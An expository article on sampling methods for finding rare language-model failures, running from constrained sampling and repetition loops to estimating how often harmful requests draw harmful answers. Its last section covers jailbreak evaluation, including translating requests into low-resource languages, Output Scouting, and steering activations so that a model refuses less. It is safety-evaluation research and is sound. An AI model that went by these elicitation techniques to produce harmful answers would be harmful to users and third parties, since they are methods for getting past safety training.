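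The weights also restore the correct proportions. In 1,000 masked samples, the 900 copies of AX have a total weight of 9 and the 100 copies of BX have a total weight of 50, which gives the correct ratio of about 15 to 85. To get a representative set, the tester draws from these samples, picking each one with probability proportional to its weight.

The estimate becomes noisy when a few samples hold most of the weight. If the tester draws ten masked samples from the tree, there is a 35% chance that all are AX. The estimate is then 0.01, a sixth of the true value, and because all ten weights are identical, the tester can't tell from the sample that the estimate is too low. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 620 masked samples, compared with 1,600 random ones.

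Weighted masking never needs more samples than random sampling for the same accuracy. Each weight is a product of numbers no greater than 1, so its square is no greater than the weight, and the variance can't exceed Z(1 − Z), the variance of counting failures in random samples. But weighted masking may need just as many samples. Suppose B came up once in 1,000 outputs and always led to X, while X almost never followed A. Masked sampling would then reach BX once in 1,000 draws, as often as random sampling does.

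Longer outputs make the weights more uneven, because small differences at each step multiply. If the mask permits 90% of the probability at each of 50 steps in one output and 80% in another, the first has about 360 times the weight of the second. *Sequential Monte Carlo*, the method in which Dang and colleagues use their proposals, addresses this during generation. It extends many partial outputs in parallel, updates their weights after each token, and resamples the group so that high-weight outputs are copied and low-weight ones are dropped. It can't recover a kind of failure once the group has lost all the partial outputs that could lead to it.

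### Rejection sampling with a memory

Rejection sampling, or "guess-and-check", introduces no distortion, but it discards most of its draws when the required text is rare. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test files for the SQLite database engine, and only 2 of 500 outputs followed the required grammar.

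Much of the waste in plain rejection sampling comes from drawing the same rejected outputs again. In the small tree, 89% of the draws are AY, and the method discards every one. *Adaptive rejection sampling* removes AY's probability of 0.891 after discarding it once, leaving 0.109 for the other three outputs.

The removal has to affect the first token as well as the second. For every partial text *u*, the program therefore stores the probability *r*(*u*) that a continuation of *u* avoids everything ruled out so far. It draws the next token *a* with probability

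$$p(a \mid u)\,\frac{r(ua)}{r(u)}.$$

Without AY, *r* is 0.01 for A, still 1 for B, and 0.109 for the empty text. The chance of starting with A falls from 90% to 0.9 × 0.01/0.109, or 8%, and the chance that a draw contains X rises from 5.9% to 54%. A local mask changes only the second step, so it leaves the chance of starting with A at 90%.

If the program knew from the start how likely each partial text was to end in the required way, it could draw from the constrained distribution without discarding any samples. Park and colleagues call this likelihood *expected future grammaticality* because their required texts follow a grammar. In the tree, it is 0.01 after A and 0.5 after B, so the program should choose A or B as the first token in the ratio 0.9 × 0.01 to 0.1 × 0.5, which is again 15 to 85. Their 2024 method, ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures), starts by assuming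 the likelihood is 1 everywhere, which amounts to local masking. After each output, it lowers its estimates along the path it just took.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues describe how ASAp eventually approaches the right distribution but can move away from it first. Suppose the first output is BX. ASAp then has the correct figure for B, 0.5, but still uses 1 for A, so the next output is AX with probability 0.9/0.95, or 95%, which is further from the correct 15% than masking was. On the SQLite task, 100 ASAp samples fitted the constrained distribution worse than masked samples did, and Park and colleagues' own experiments showed that convergence can take thousands of samples.

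In *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) attribute ASAp's distortion to the mask it uses to complete every output. Their method, CARS, first appeared in 2025. It keeps a record of ruled-out text similar to ASAp's, but discards a draw and starts again whenever the draw reaches text that can't meet the requirement.

| Branches explored so far | ASAp: next output | CARS: next draw |
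|---|---|---|
| None | AX 90%, BX 10% | AX 0.9%, BX 5%, discard 94% |
| After B only | AX 95%, BX 5% | AX 0.9%, BX 5%, discard 94% |
| After A only | AX 8%, BX 92% | AX 8%, BX 46%, discard 46% |
| After both | AX 15%, BX 85% | AX 15%, BX 85% |

Among the draws that CARS keeps, the ratio is 15 to 85 in every row. This always holds because, at any stage, CARS produces an acceptable output *x* with probability *p*(*x*)/*r*, where *r* is the total probability not yet ruled out. Dividing by the same *r* for every output preserves their proportions. Ruling out more text makes *r* smaller, so CARS discards a smaller share of its draws.

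*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) compares methods by how far they go back after an error. It describes masking as going back one token and ASAp as going back to the beginning. Run that way, ASAp would discard faulty outputs as adaptive rejection sampling does, avoiding the early bias that Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found. The paper's own method goes back a random distance, usually to a recent point where many next tokens were plausible, which makes it faster but introduces some distortion.

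CARS also learns more from each draw than the older adaptive method, which records only the error it has seen. At every position in a draw, CARS uses a grammar checker to find the tokens that could not have come next and rules them all out, even when the draw was acceptable. In Parys and colleagues' worked example, after one faulty arithmetic expression, the older method removes 9% of the total probability and CARS removes more than 60%. In one programming task, only one of 128,256 tokens could begin a solution. CARS ruled out the rest with one query, while the older method would have needed a separate failed draw for each.

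The record typically took 431 megabytes of memory in Parys and colleagues' tests, but 285 gigabytes in the worst case. A tester can stop adding to it at any point and keep sampling without bias. With the record frozen, the tester can also measure the failure probability by multiplying the share of draws that CARS keeps by the remaining probability *r*. In the tree, after AY is removed, this is 54% × 0.109 = 0.059.

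Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead start from a masked output and revise it in steps. Each step keeps the output up to a random point, redraws the rest under the mask and decides by chance whether to accept the new version. In the simplest variant, which redraws everything, the chance of acceptance is the new weight divided by the old one, or 1 if the new weight is larger. A move from AX to BX is always accepted, while the reverse move is accepted one time in 50. After enough steps, the share of AX settles at 15%. It would still be 37% after ten steps, the number Parys and colleagues allow this method in their comparisons.

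### Fuzzing, where variety matters

Parys and colleagues compared these samplers on generating seeds for a *fuzzer*, a task where variety matters. A fuzzer looks for bugs in a program by randomly altering valid inputs, called seeds, and running the program on the results. If the seeds are malformed, the program rejects them immediately, and if they are all alike, the fuzzer keeps testing the same code. A language model can write seeds, but a sampler that distorts the model's distribution may leave parts of the program untested.

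They used three targets: json-c, which reads JSON files, SQLite, and libxml2, which reads XML documents. Three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters wrote the seeds, with and without the grammar in the prompt, which makes 18 settings. Each sampler had 2,000 attempts to produce 100 valid seeds. The fuzzer AFL++ then ran for an hour on each set, five times over, and the researchers counted the lines of the program's source code that it reached. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without the grammar in the prompt, with 95% confidence intervals:

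| Target | Attempts CARS needed | Lines reached: masking | Lines reached: stepwise revision | Lines reached: CARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 130 | 2,870 ± 30 | 3,100 ± 40 | 3,230 ± 50 |
| SQLite | 1,004 | 20,726 ± 236 | 21,041 ± 315 | 22,456 ± 315 |
| XML | 440 | 7,117 ± 178 | 7,964 ± 356 | 7,984 ± 264 |

Plain rejection sampling ran out of attempts in all 18 settings, and the older adaptive method ran out in 15. CARS finished 16. A simpler version of CARS that rules out only impossible first tokens finished 15, including one that CARS did not finish. Many of the wasted attempts therefore seem to go wrong at the first token.

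CARS seeds reached more code than masked seeds in all 16 settings, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap in 14. This is good evidence that the distortion from masking hurts results in practice. The advantage over stepwise revision is much less certain. The intervals overlap in 11 settings, CARS is clearly ahead in four, and stepwise revision is clearly ahead in one. The comparison also uses the same number of seeds from each sampler, although masking needs only 100 attempts to make them and stepwise revision uses 1,000. Given as many attempts as CARS, masking could have produced several times as many seeds, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap those would have closed.

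Parys and colleagues had first tried a harder version of the SQLite task, in which every file had to contain a particular timeout setting that the prompt didn't mention. None of 2,000 random samples contained it, and CARS kept fewer than one draw in 1,000. They recommend approximate methods for such cases.

### Look-ahead from a simpler model

The tester would not need to discard anything if they could quickly calculate the chance that a partial text will end in the required way. But calculating this for the language model itself means adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations that end that way. A much simpler model of the same text can do the sum exactly, and its answer may be close enough to guide the sampling.

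Both Dang and colleagues and Sun and Meel use a *hidden Markov model*, which generates text by moving between a fixed number of hidden states. In each state it draws a token from that state's own list of probabilities and then moves to another state at random. What comes next depends only on the current state, so there is no need to consider each possible history separately. The tester writes the required text as a finite automaton, as in ReLM, with one arrow at most for each token at each point. Let *h*ₖ(*z*, *s*) be the probability that the next *k* tokens complete the requirement when the simple model is in state *z* and the automaton in state *s*. Then

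$$h_k(z,s) = \sum_{v}\sum_{z'} P(v \mid z)\,P(z' \mid z)\,h_{k-1}(z', \delta(s,v)),$$

where *v* runs over the vocabulary, *z*′ over the hidden states, and δ(*s*, *v*) is the automaton's state after token *v*. With no tokens left, *h*₀ is 1 if the automaton has reached an end state and 0 otherwise. The program works backwards from there, storing one table for each remaining length.

Sun and Meel multiply the language model's probability for each next token by the simple model's estimate of eventual success. The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose that in the small tree it is 0.02 after A and 0.4 after B, while the true values are 0.01 and 0.5. A is then chosen as the first token 31% of the time, the weights are 0.029 for AX and 0.0725 for BX, and their average is still 0.059. Because the weights are so similar, about 12 samples give a relative error of 10%, compared with 620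 for masking.

A bad estimate from the simple model can do worse than masking, though. If the simple model gave X no chance after B, the search would never produce BX, and the tester's estimate would settle at 0.009 however many samples were drawn. If it gave X a tiny chance, BX would turn up very rarely and with a very large weight. The argument that masking never needs more samples than random sampling no longer applies, because these weights can exceed 1.

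Dang and colleagues trained their hidden Markov models on two million samples from the language model. Drawing the samples took about two hours on one processor, and training took up to three hours more. On function calls in JSON with 16 parallel samples, the look-ahead raised accuracy from 69.7% to 71.6%. On database queries, it raised accuracy from 65.4% to 67.9% with four parallel samples, but lowered it from 59.8% to 56.2% with a single sample, which weights cannot correct. The look-ahead made generation 3 to 10 times slower, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model, while masking added only 8% to generation time. Given the same computing time, masking could run more samples in parallel, which may reduce the look-ahead's advantage.

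Sun and Meel extend the method to patterns for which an automaton with one arrow per token would be too large, such as "one of these 20 words occurs exactly once". Their program met all 500 test requirements, taking about 28 seconds for each. Masking also met all 500, in under three seconds, but its texts scored lower. A language model graded the texts from 1 to 4, giving the masked ones an average of about 1.8 and those from Sun and Meel's program about 2.5.

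They also prove a limit on the error in their program's approximation of the hidden Markov model's figures, but they state that it doesn't cover the gap between that model and the language model. With their settings, the limit on the distortion of a whole output is 0.1 times its length in tokens. This measure of distortion can't exceed 1, so the limit rules nothing out for texts of ten tokens or more. The approximation was far better in practice, with a worst error of 0.3% at any step in the 232 cases they could check. A tester who wants a failure probability for the language model also has to apply importance weights.

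### Requiring a failure instead of a format

Most of these methods exist to make models produce valid code or data, or to keep bad words out. None of the derivations depends on the required text being desirable, so a tester can require a failure instead. Kuchnik et al. did this with ReLM to search for insults and memorised web addresses. The papers on the more accurate samplers did not use them to search for failures in the language model. Anaya Gonzalez et al. and Parys et al. looked for bugs in other software, using the language model only to write the test cases. Dang et al. and Sun and Meel mention toxic text as a reason to constrain a model, but in their experiments they require the model to produce function calls, database queries and harmless keywords.

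The speed results for CARS may not carry over, because requiring a word is harder than avoiding it. A sampler that must avoid a word can rule out a partial text as soon as the word appears, but one that must produce the word can't rule anything out until the text ends, since the word might still come. CARS then has no impossible tokens to remove, and each discarded output eliminates only itself. Parys and colleagues call this their method's main weakness and give the example of a requirement that fixes only the token at position 20. For a listed word with probability one in a million, CARS would probably need about as many draws as plain rejection sampling.

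CARS should do better on failures with a rigid form, such as a well-formed command that deletes a user's files, because the form excludes most tokens at every step. When the failure is a word that can appear anywhere in the output, look-ahead from a simpler model is more promising, but the simpler model learns from ordinary outputs of the language model. Two million samples would contain about two examples of a one-in-a-million failure, so the simpler model's estimates would be least reliable for the rare failures the search is meant to find.

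## Searching for repetition instead of penalising it in training

Repetition can begin anywhere in an output, and most definitions of it have no automaton of practical size, so few of the samplers in the previous section can force it. Developers have mostly responded by training models not to repeat themselves. A tester can also search a trained model for repetition, using a method from the 1950s that needs only a program to count repeats as the text grows.

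### What counts as repetition

The easiest case is a fixed phrase that occurs *k* times. A finite automaton only has to track how much of the phrase it has just read and how many copies are complete, so a 30-character phrase repeated five times needs about 150 states.

The tester usually doesn't know which phrase will repeat. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, count a response as looping if any *30-gram* (30 consecutive words or tokens) appears in it at least 20 times. An automaton for this rule would have to keep track of every 30-gram it had read, because any of them might recur. Even an automaton that only detected whether some token occurs twice would have to record which tokens had appeared so far, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 2 to the power of 100,000 possible sets. A program that checks the text as it is generated needs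 only a table of counts, updated after each token.

Under a stricter definition, a loop must last until the model reaches its length limit. To detect one, a program compares the latest tokens with those one period earlier. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, look for periods of up to 400 tokens. This exact check can miss obvious failures. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) gives the example of a numbered list with the same phrase on every line. The number changes each time, so the tokens never repeat exactly, and a second check has to look for the phrase in the printed text.

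The measured rate of looping also depends on the thresholds. With greedy decoding, the reasoning model QwQ-32B looped in 4% of its answers to competition maths problems by Pipis and colleagues' rule, but in 49% when any 10-gram occurring ten times counted as a loop. The researchers read the extra cases and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a formula repeated for good reason.

Some studies instead use a graded score, which is the share of a text's 4-grams that are duplicates. A text of 100 tokens has 97 overlapping 4-grams, and if 54 of them are distinct, the score is 1 − 54/97, or about 0.44.

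### Why repetition feeds itself

Pipis and colleagues trace the start of many loops to steps that a model has not learned well. Suppose the training data continue a proof 70% of the time and restate an earlier fact 30% of the time. If the model has not learned which of five possible next steps is right, it splits the 70% evenly and gives each 14%. Restating the fact is then the most likely single step, so greedy decoding picks it, and picks it again when the model gets back to the same point.

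Each copy then makes another more likely. In the reasoning traces Pipis and colleagues examined, the next-token probabilities looked normal at the start of a loop and became increasingly concentrated on a single token as it went on. They suggest that models learn this from the few training documents that repeat a passage many times. To test this, they trained a small model on walks through a graph and made one example in 1,000 an endless loop. Those examples were too rare to noticeably affect the start of a walk, but once the model had gone round a few times, its probability of going round again rose towards 1. When the training data had no such loops, that probability stayed roughly constant.

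Duan, Pang and colleagues found in *Circular Reasoning* (2026) that when a reasoning model repeated itself, its internal activations became almost identical from one repetition to the next. They attribute this to the model attending mainly to the start of the text and the most recent tokens, which by then are all repetition. *LoopGuard* (2026) describes the same kind of self-reinforcing state and cites earlier work on prompts that reliably cause it.

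Chen and Wang studied how loops end. While a loop continues word for word, its text is fixed, so one forward pass gives all its token probabilities. If *Q*ⱼ is the probability of completing another copy after *j* copies, then after *k* copies the chance of at least *m* more is

$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ more}) = \prod_{j=k}^{k+m-1} Q_j.$$

Suppose a model is repeating a loop of ten tokens, each with probability 0.99. It will repeat the loop once more with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90, and 20 more times with probability 0.13, so the loop will probably end before then. But many systems use *top-p sampling*, which keeps only the fewest most likely tokens whose total probability reaches *p*. With *p* = 0.9, the next token of the loop is always the only one kept, so the loop never ends.

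Chen and Wang call this a lock. They gave eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters sentences and short lines repeated up to 200 times. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages were still locked during the last ten repetitions, but none were with unrestricted sampling. Because Chen and Wang supplied the repetition, these figures measure how hard it is to leave a loop, not how often one starts.

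### How often recent models loop

Loops are common in small reasoning models at low temperature. Pipis and colleagues tested nine open models on the AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of its answers and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, but QwQ-32B, whose answers it was trained on, looped in only 4%. Higher temperatures removed most loops, but the smaller models' answers were still longer than the larger ones', which suggests the underlying mistakes remained.

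Larger commercial models loop much less. Duan and colleagues wrote 700 problems of kinds they had seen trigger loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 looped on 62% of them, compared with 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.1, both in thinking mode. Both commercial models date from 2025 and have newer successors. Nearly all their loops were repeated digits. Some long divisions correctly produce recurring decimals, so a loop test for arithmetic has to allow for them.

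Neither commercial model looped on any of the 30 AIME problems from 2025. By the rule of three, this excludes only looping rates above about 10%.

How often models loop also depends on the type of text. At default settings, Chen and Wang found loops in 21% of Qwen3-4B's outputs and 16% of Llama-3.1-8B's when the prompt asked for structured text such as records or lists, compared with 0% and 7% for ordinary prose. Random sampling can measure rates of several per cent, so a special search is useful for prompts on which a model almost never loops.

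### Penalising repetition in training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, proposed the best-known training penalty. Ordinary training lowers −log *p*(*x*ₜ), where *p*(*x*ₜ) is the probability of the correct next token. *Unlikelihood training* adds a term for a set *C* of tokens that the model should avoid:

$$L_t = -\log p(x_t) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C} \log\bigl(1 - p(c)\bigr).$$

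In the token-level version, *C* contains every token that has already appeared in the passage, except the correct next token. With α = 1, an unwanted token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 0.01. The sequence-level version has the model write 100-token continuations during training and penalises each token that is part of a repeated n-gram.

Welleck and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia articles and measured duplicate 4-grams in its greedy continuations. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better.

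| Training | Duplicate 4-grams | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 25.64 |
| Token-level penalty | 28.3% | 26.91 |
| Token- and sequence-level penalties | 5.8% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | – |

The sequence-level stage took only 1,500 training steps, and crowdworkers preferred the resulting model's text to the original's in 82% of comparisons. Perplexity rose slightly, by about 4%. The model still duplicated 4-grams about ten times as often as people do.

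The token-level penalty can, as a side effect, raise the scores of tokens that make no sense in the context. Welleck and colleagues' equations show that when an unwanted token has a probability above one half and α is 1, a training step raises the score of every other token. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) attributes the token-level version's weak results to this effect.

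*Joint Repetition Suppression and Content Moderation of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2023) used the same loss to discourage both repetition and text on a blocklist. Their model, a version of BART, turned bullet points into paragraphs. Duplicate 4-grams fell from 50.6% to 5.9%, and the share of sentences with grammatical errors fell from 3.4% to 2.3%. Measures of overlap with human-written paragraphs changed little. But 100 training steps took 729 seconds instead of 25.

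The blocklist penalty did less well, reducing the number of outputs containing a listed phrase from 119 to 84. In the example that Zhang and colleagues present as a success, the notes included the fact that abortion is illegal in Malta. The trained model avoided the word "abortion", which counts as an improvement by this measure, but it wrote instead that it was illegal there to carry out an unplanned pregnancy without the mother's consent.

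### Repetition across many outputs

A model can also overuse a phrase without repeating it within one answer. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush et al., 2025) looks for such phrases by comparing 2,000 stories by a model with human writing. It ranks words and short phrases by their frequency in the model's text divided by their frequency in the human text. The name "Elara" was about 85,000 times as common in stories by Google's Gemma-3-12B as in human text. The ratio is this large partly because the name is rare in human writing, but the ranking still gives a tester specific words and phrases to blacklist.

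Their sampler checks the text after each token. When a listed phrase is complete, the sampler goes back to its first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. The size of the reduction is adjustable, and a mild one may not remove the phrase. In one example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving and "Tapestry" has probability 0.99. A mild setting divides this by 100, to 0.0099. The next candidate, "Mural", has only 0.0005, too little to pass a filter that removes tokens less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one, so the model writes "Tapestry" anyway. At full strength, the sampler removed every listed phrase. It also generated 69% fewer tokens per second with a list of 1,000 patterns and 96% fewer with 8,000, though Paech and colleagues regard lists this long as a stress test.

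To avoid that drawback, they train the model on the sampler's corrections. Each training example consists of the text so far, the rejected first token and several acceptable alternatives. The loss raises the alternatives' scores until they exceed the rejected token's score by a set margin, then switches off. Another term keeps the scores of all other tokens close to their original values.

On Gemma-3-12B, this method removed 83% to 92% of the listed phrases, depending on the length of the list, and barely changed the writing scores given by GPT-5. Direct preference optimisation, a standard method of training on preferred and rejected answers, removed about 81% and lowered the writing score from 68 to between 55 and 63. With the 2,000-pattern list, however, the first method lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 59.0% to 55.9%. On Llama-3.3-70B, which was more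 easily damaged, the researchers trained only the output layer and removed 66% of the phrases.

### Searching by multilevel splitting

Random sampling wastes most of its effort on outputs that never begin to repeat. *Multilevel splitting* concentrates on those that do. As *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) explains, the method goes back to Kahn and Harris in 1951 and breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. If reaching *k* repeats means passing through 1, 2, 3 and so on, then

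$$P(k\ \text{repeats}) = P(1) \times P(2 \mid 1) \times \dots \times P(k \mid k-1),$$

where *P*(2 | 1) is the chance of a second repeat given a first.

The tester draws ordinary outputs, stops each one at its first repeat, and discards those that end without one. The tester then makes several copies of each remaining output, lets the model continue every copy by ordinary sampling until the next repeat, and discards and copies again. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) describes this copying version for random processes in general. The copies share a beginning but soon diverge because the model draws their next tokens independently. The procedure does not alter the model, a property that *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) describes as the main advantage of splitting methods.

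Here is an illustration with invented numbers. The failure is a sentence that the model writes and then repeats four times.

| Stage | Continuations | Reach the next repeat | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First repeat | 1,000 from the prompt | 20 | 0.02 |
| Second repeat | 1,000 (50 copies of each survivor) | 300 | 0.3 |
| Third repeat | 900 (3 copies of each) | 630 | 0.7 |
| Fourth repeat | 630 (1 copy of each) | 567 | 0.9 |

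The estimated failure probability is 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.0038. The copying doesn't bias this figure, because each final text counts as only 1/50 × 1/3, or 1/150, of an ordinary output. The 567 failures therefore count as 3.8 in the original 1,000.

The tester now has 567 failing texts, where random sampling would have given about four. But the estimate is hardly more accurate, with a relative error of at least 23%, compared with 27% for the same number of random outputs (3,530). Almost all of the error comes from the first stage, which produced 20 successes. Every later text derives from those 20, so the 567 failures are also less varied than their number suggests.

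Each repeat makes the next more likely, so the first is the hardest to reach, and levels based on the number of complete repeats don't divide that step. It would be better to base the levels on progress towards the first repeat, such as how many tokens in a row the model has copied from an earlier passage. Suppose the first repeat has a probability of one in 100,000, and five such levels divide it into steps that each succeed one time in ten. In the ideal case, 1,000 continuations per level estimate this probability with a relative error of about 21%. Random sampling would need 2.2 million outputs to achieve the same error.

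In practice, the levels won't be so even. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) lists choosing them as one of the method's two practical problems. Adaptive versions set each level during the run, for example at the score that the best tenth of the samples have reached. The score must also rise before the failure happens. Duan and colleagues found that reasoning models usually restate the same ideas in different words before they repeat sentences exactly, so a measure of similarity in meaning might provide earlier levels.

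Once a text is in an exact loop, the tester can stop sampling and use Chen and Wang's product to calculate the chance that the loop will last to the length limit. Splitting can't help with greedy decoding because every copy continues identically, so the tester can only vary the prompt.

No published experiment appears to have used splitting to search a language model for repetition. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) adapted it to estimate the chance that a random input makes a chosen token the model's top prediction. They worked with models of one, two and four layers and probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their program copies the model's internal activations instead of texts, and moves them towards the target token in small random steps. The steps rely on a fitted approximation of how activations are normally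 distributed, and any error in it biases the result. In a comparison that treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, the method beat the best existing one on two of the three models and roughly tied on the other. When underestimates counted for more, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A search for repeated text wouldn't need the approximation, since the tester can use the model itself to continue each copied text.

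### What a penalty and a search can each reveal

A training penalty reduces how often a model produces the pattern it targets, but penalising repeated n-grams may do little to stop a model from repeating the same mistake in different words, as OpenThinker3-1.5B did in one of Pipis and colleagues' examples.

DRY, a penalty that many people use when running models on their own computers, shows how such gaps arise. It acts during sampling, not training, and penalises tokens that would extend a repeat of earlier text, with a larger penalty for longer repeats. To protect formatting, it resets the match length at every new line, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. In a loop of short lines, the match never gets long, so the penalty stays small. Chen and Wang found 199 loops that survived DRY, and none had more than seven tokens between resets. When they added a penalty that counts copies regardless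 of punctuation, the number of loops in 1,800 structured outputs fell from 167 to 34, and none of them reached the length limit. They found the gap by analysing DRY's formula and confirmed it by ordinary sampling, which was enough because these loops were common.

A search by splitting could check for rarer loops in the same way, before and after training, and would also show at which stage the penalty had worked. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the failure probability falls from 0.0038 to about 0.0004 after training. The first repeat might have become ten times rarer while the other stages stayed the same. Or the model might start repeating as often as before but usually stop, with stage probabilities of 0.02, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. In either case, a thousand random outputs would probably contain no failures. But if a user pasted in text that already repeated itself, the first model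 would still get stuck, while the second would usually recover.

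## Estimating how often a prompt leads to a harmful answer

A program can count repeated phrases while a text is still growing. Detecting harm usually requires a judge that scores the finished answer, so a search for harmful answers can't follow an automaton or use a running count to tell whether a failure is getting closer. Angell and colleagues instead sample from an altered copy of the target model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. Before building the method, they measured how much a test misses when it samples only one answer per request.

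### The same request, 10,000 times

The 313 harmful requests came from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse. None contained a *jailbreak*, wording designed to get around safety training. The comparison of one greedy answer with 10,000 answers at temperature 1 covered Llama-3.1-8B and four other open models trained for safety.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
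|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, 0.3% is one request and 17.9% is 56. Some of the rise comes from switching from greedy decoding to temperature 1, and the table doesn't separate that from the effect of asking more often. The last column also counts a request that gets a harmful answer half the time the same as a request that gets one once in 10,000 tries, so it is a poor measure of how often a user would see a harmful answer.

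The number of samples can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie on greedy answers. With a modest number of samples, Llama gives harmful answers to fewer requests, but the order reverses after about 1,000 samples per request. The number of requests answered harmfully by Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B differs by two on greedy answers, but by almost 150 after 10,000 samples.

Other researchers recommend far fewer samples. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) finds that judging each prompt by a single answer misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and advises sampling at least three answers. Three may be enough to tell whether a model usually refuses, but even if all three are harmless, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a harmful answer is 63%. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports harmful answers at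 every temperature tested and warns against relying on three samples or fewer.

### False alarms among rare failures

A judge that is almost always right can still produce most of the failures in such a count. If it wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability *f*, the chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 harmless answers is 1 − (1 − *f*)^10,000, or 63% when *f* is one in 10,000. Even if neither model ever gave a harmful answer, a false-alarm rate of one in 7,400 would produce Llama-3.1-8B's 74%, and a rate of one in 50,000 would produce Olmo-3-7B's 17.9%. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 150,000 harmless answers without a false alarm to show that a judge's rate is below one in 50,000.

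The figure for Olmo-3-7B is somewhat reassuring about the others, because the same judge scored all five models. If the judge's false-alarm rate were the same for every model, it could be no higher than about one in 50,000, and false alarms would affect at most 18% of Llama's requests. But the rate probably varies between models, because a judge is more likely to misclassify a long, vague answer than a one-line refusal. One Llama answer that scored 0.75, just enough to count as harmful, warned that fake passports are illegal and then began to list the "general steps" in making one. Deciding whether such a list would help anyone is harder than deciding whether the model refused.

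Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much two judges can disagree. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older model, at temperature 0.8. With one answer per request, no judge found a harmful answer. With 100 answers per request, a judge that looks only for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as failures, while a language model following StrongREJECT's criteria counted 25. Some answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

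In the same study, the researchers translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The phrase-matching judge counted 96% of these attacks as successes, and the language-model judge counted 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, and that picking the worst of many answers can amplify false positives.

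The simplest remedy is to have people read the flagged answers. One confirmed harmful answer is enough to keep a request on the list, and a request that rarely fails has few flagged answers to read. Reading them doesn't catch harmful answers that the judge misses. Importance sampling doesn't remove either kind of error, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the target model's answers, whether or not they are harmful.

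### Output Scouting

An early way to get more failures from a fixed number of samples was to vary the temperature. In *Output Scouting*, Bell and Fonseca (2024) imagined an auditor who can query a model about 1,000 times. To audit the model's default behaviour, they asked plain yes-or-no questions to which a "yes" could do serious harm, such as whether an employer can fire someone for being pregnant.

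Their program draws tokens at one temperature while recording the probability that each token has at the model's usual temperature. It summarises an output of *n* tokens by the geometric mean of the recorded probabilities:

$$\bar{p}(x) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}.$$

After a few outputs, the program fits a cubic curve that predicts this mean from the drawing temperature. It uses the curve to choose the temperature for each new output, so that the means follow the distribution the auditor wants, such as one spread evenly between 0 and 1 or one concentrated near 0.

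Bell and Fonseca tried six questions on two models, with 1,000 outputs of up to 30 tokens for each question. They discarded unintelligible text, and human readers then identified the dangerous answers. Scouting that concentrated on low probabilities found 155 dangerous answers from Llama-3-8B and 228 from Mistral-7B, while ordinary sampling at temperature 0.5 found 27 from Llama and 5 from Mistral. For the question about pregnancy, scouting found 43 from each model and ordinary sampling found none.

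Users would almost never see most of these answers. For a question about ignoring a court summons, the failures that scouting drew from Llama had an average geometric mean token probability of 0.06, compared with 0.50 for failures from ordinary sampling. For a 30-token text, these values correspond to probabilities of about 10⁻³⁶ and 10⁻⁹. There may be a great many of the rarer texts, but counting those found doesn't give their combined probability, so scouting provides examples of failures but not the probability of failure.

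Bell and Fonseca also noticed that some dangerous answers are improbable only at the start. Once the model has written "Yes, you can", the rest of the answer may be likely. Angell and colleagues' method can exploit this pattern.

### Weighting answers from an altered model

Angell and colleagues make the altered model, *q*, without further training, by shifting the target model's internal activations while it runs so that it refuses less often. They draw *k* answers from *q* and average their importance weights, as in weighted masking, counting harmless answers as zero. The number of answers needed for a good estimate depends on which failures *q* produces.

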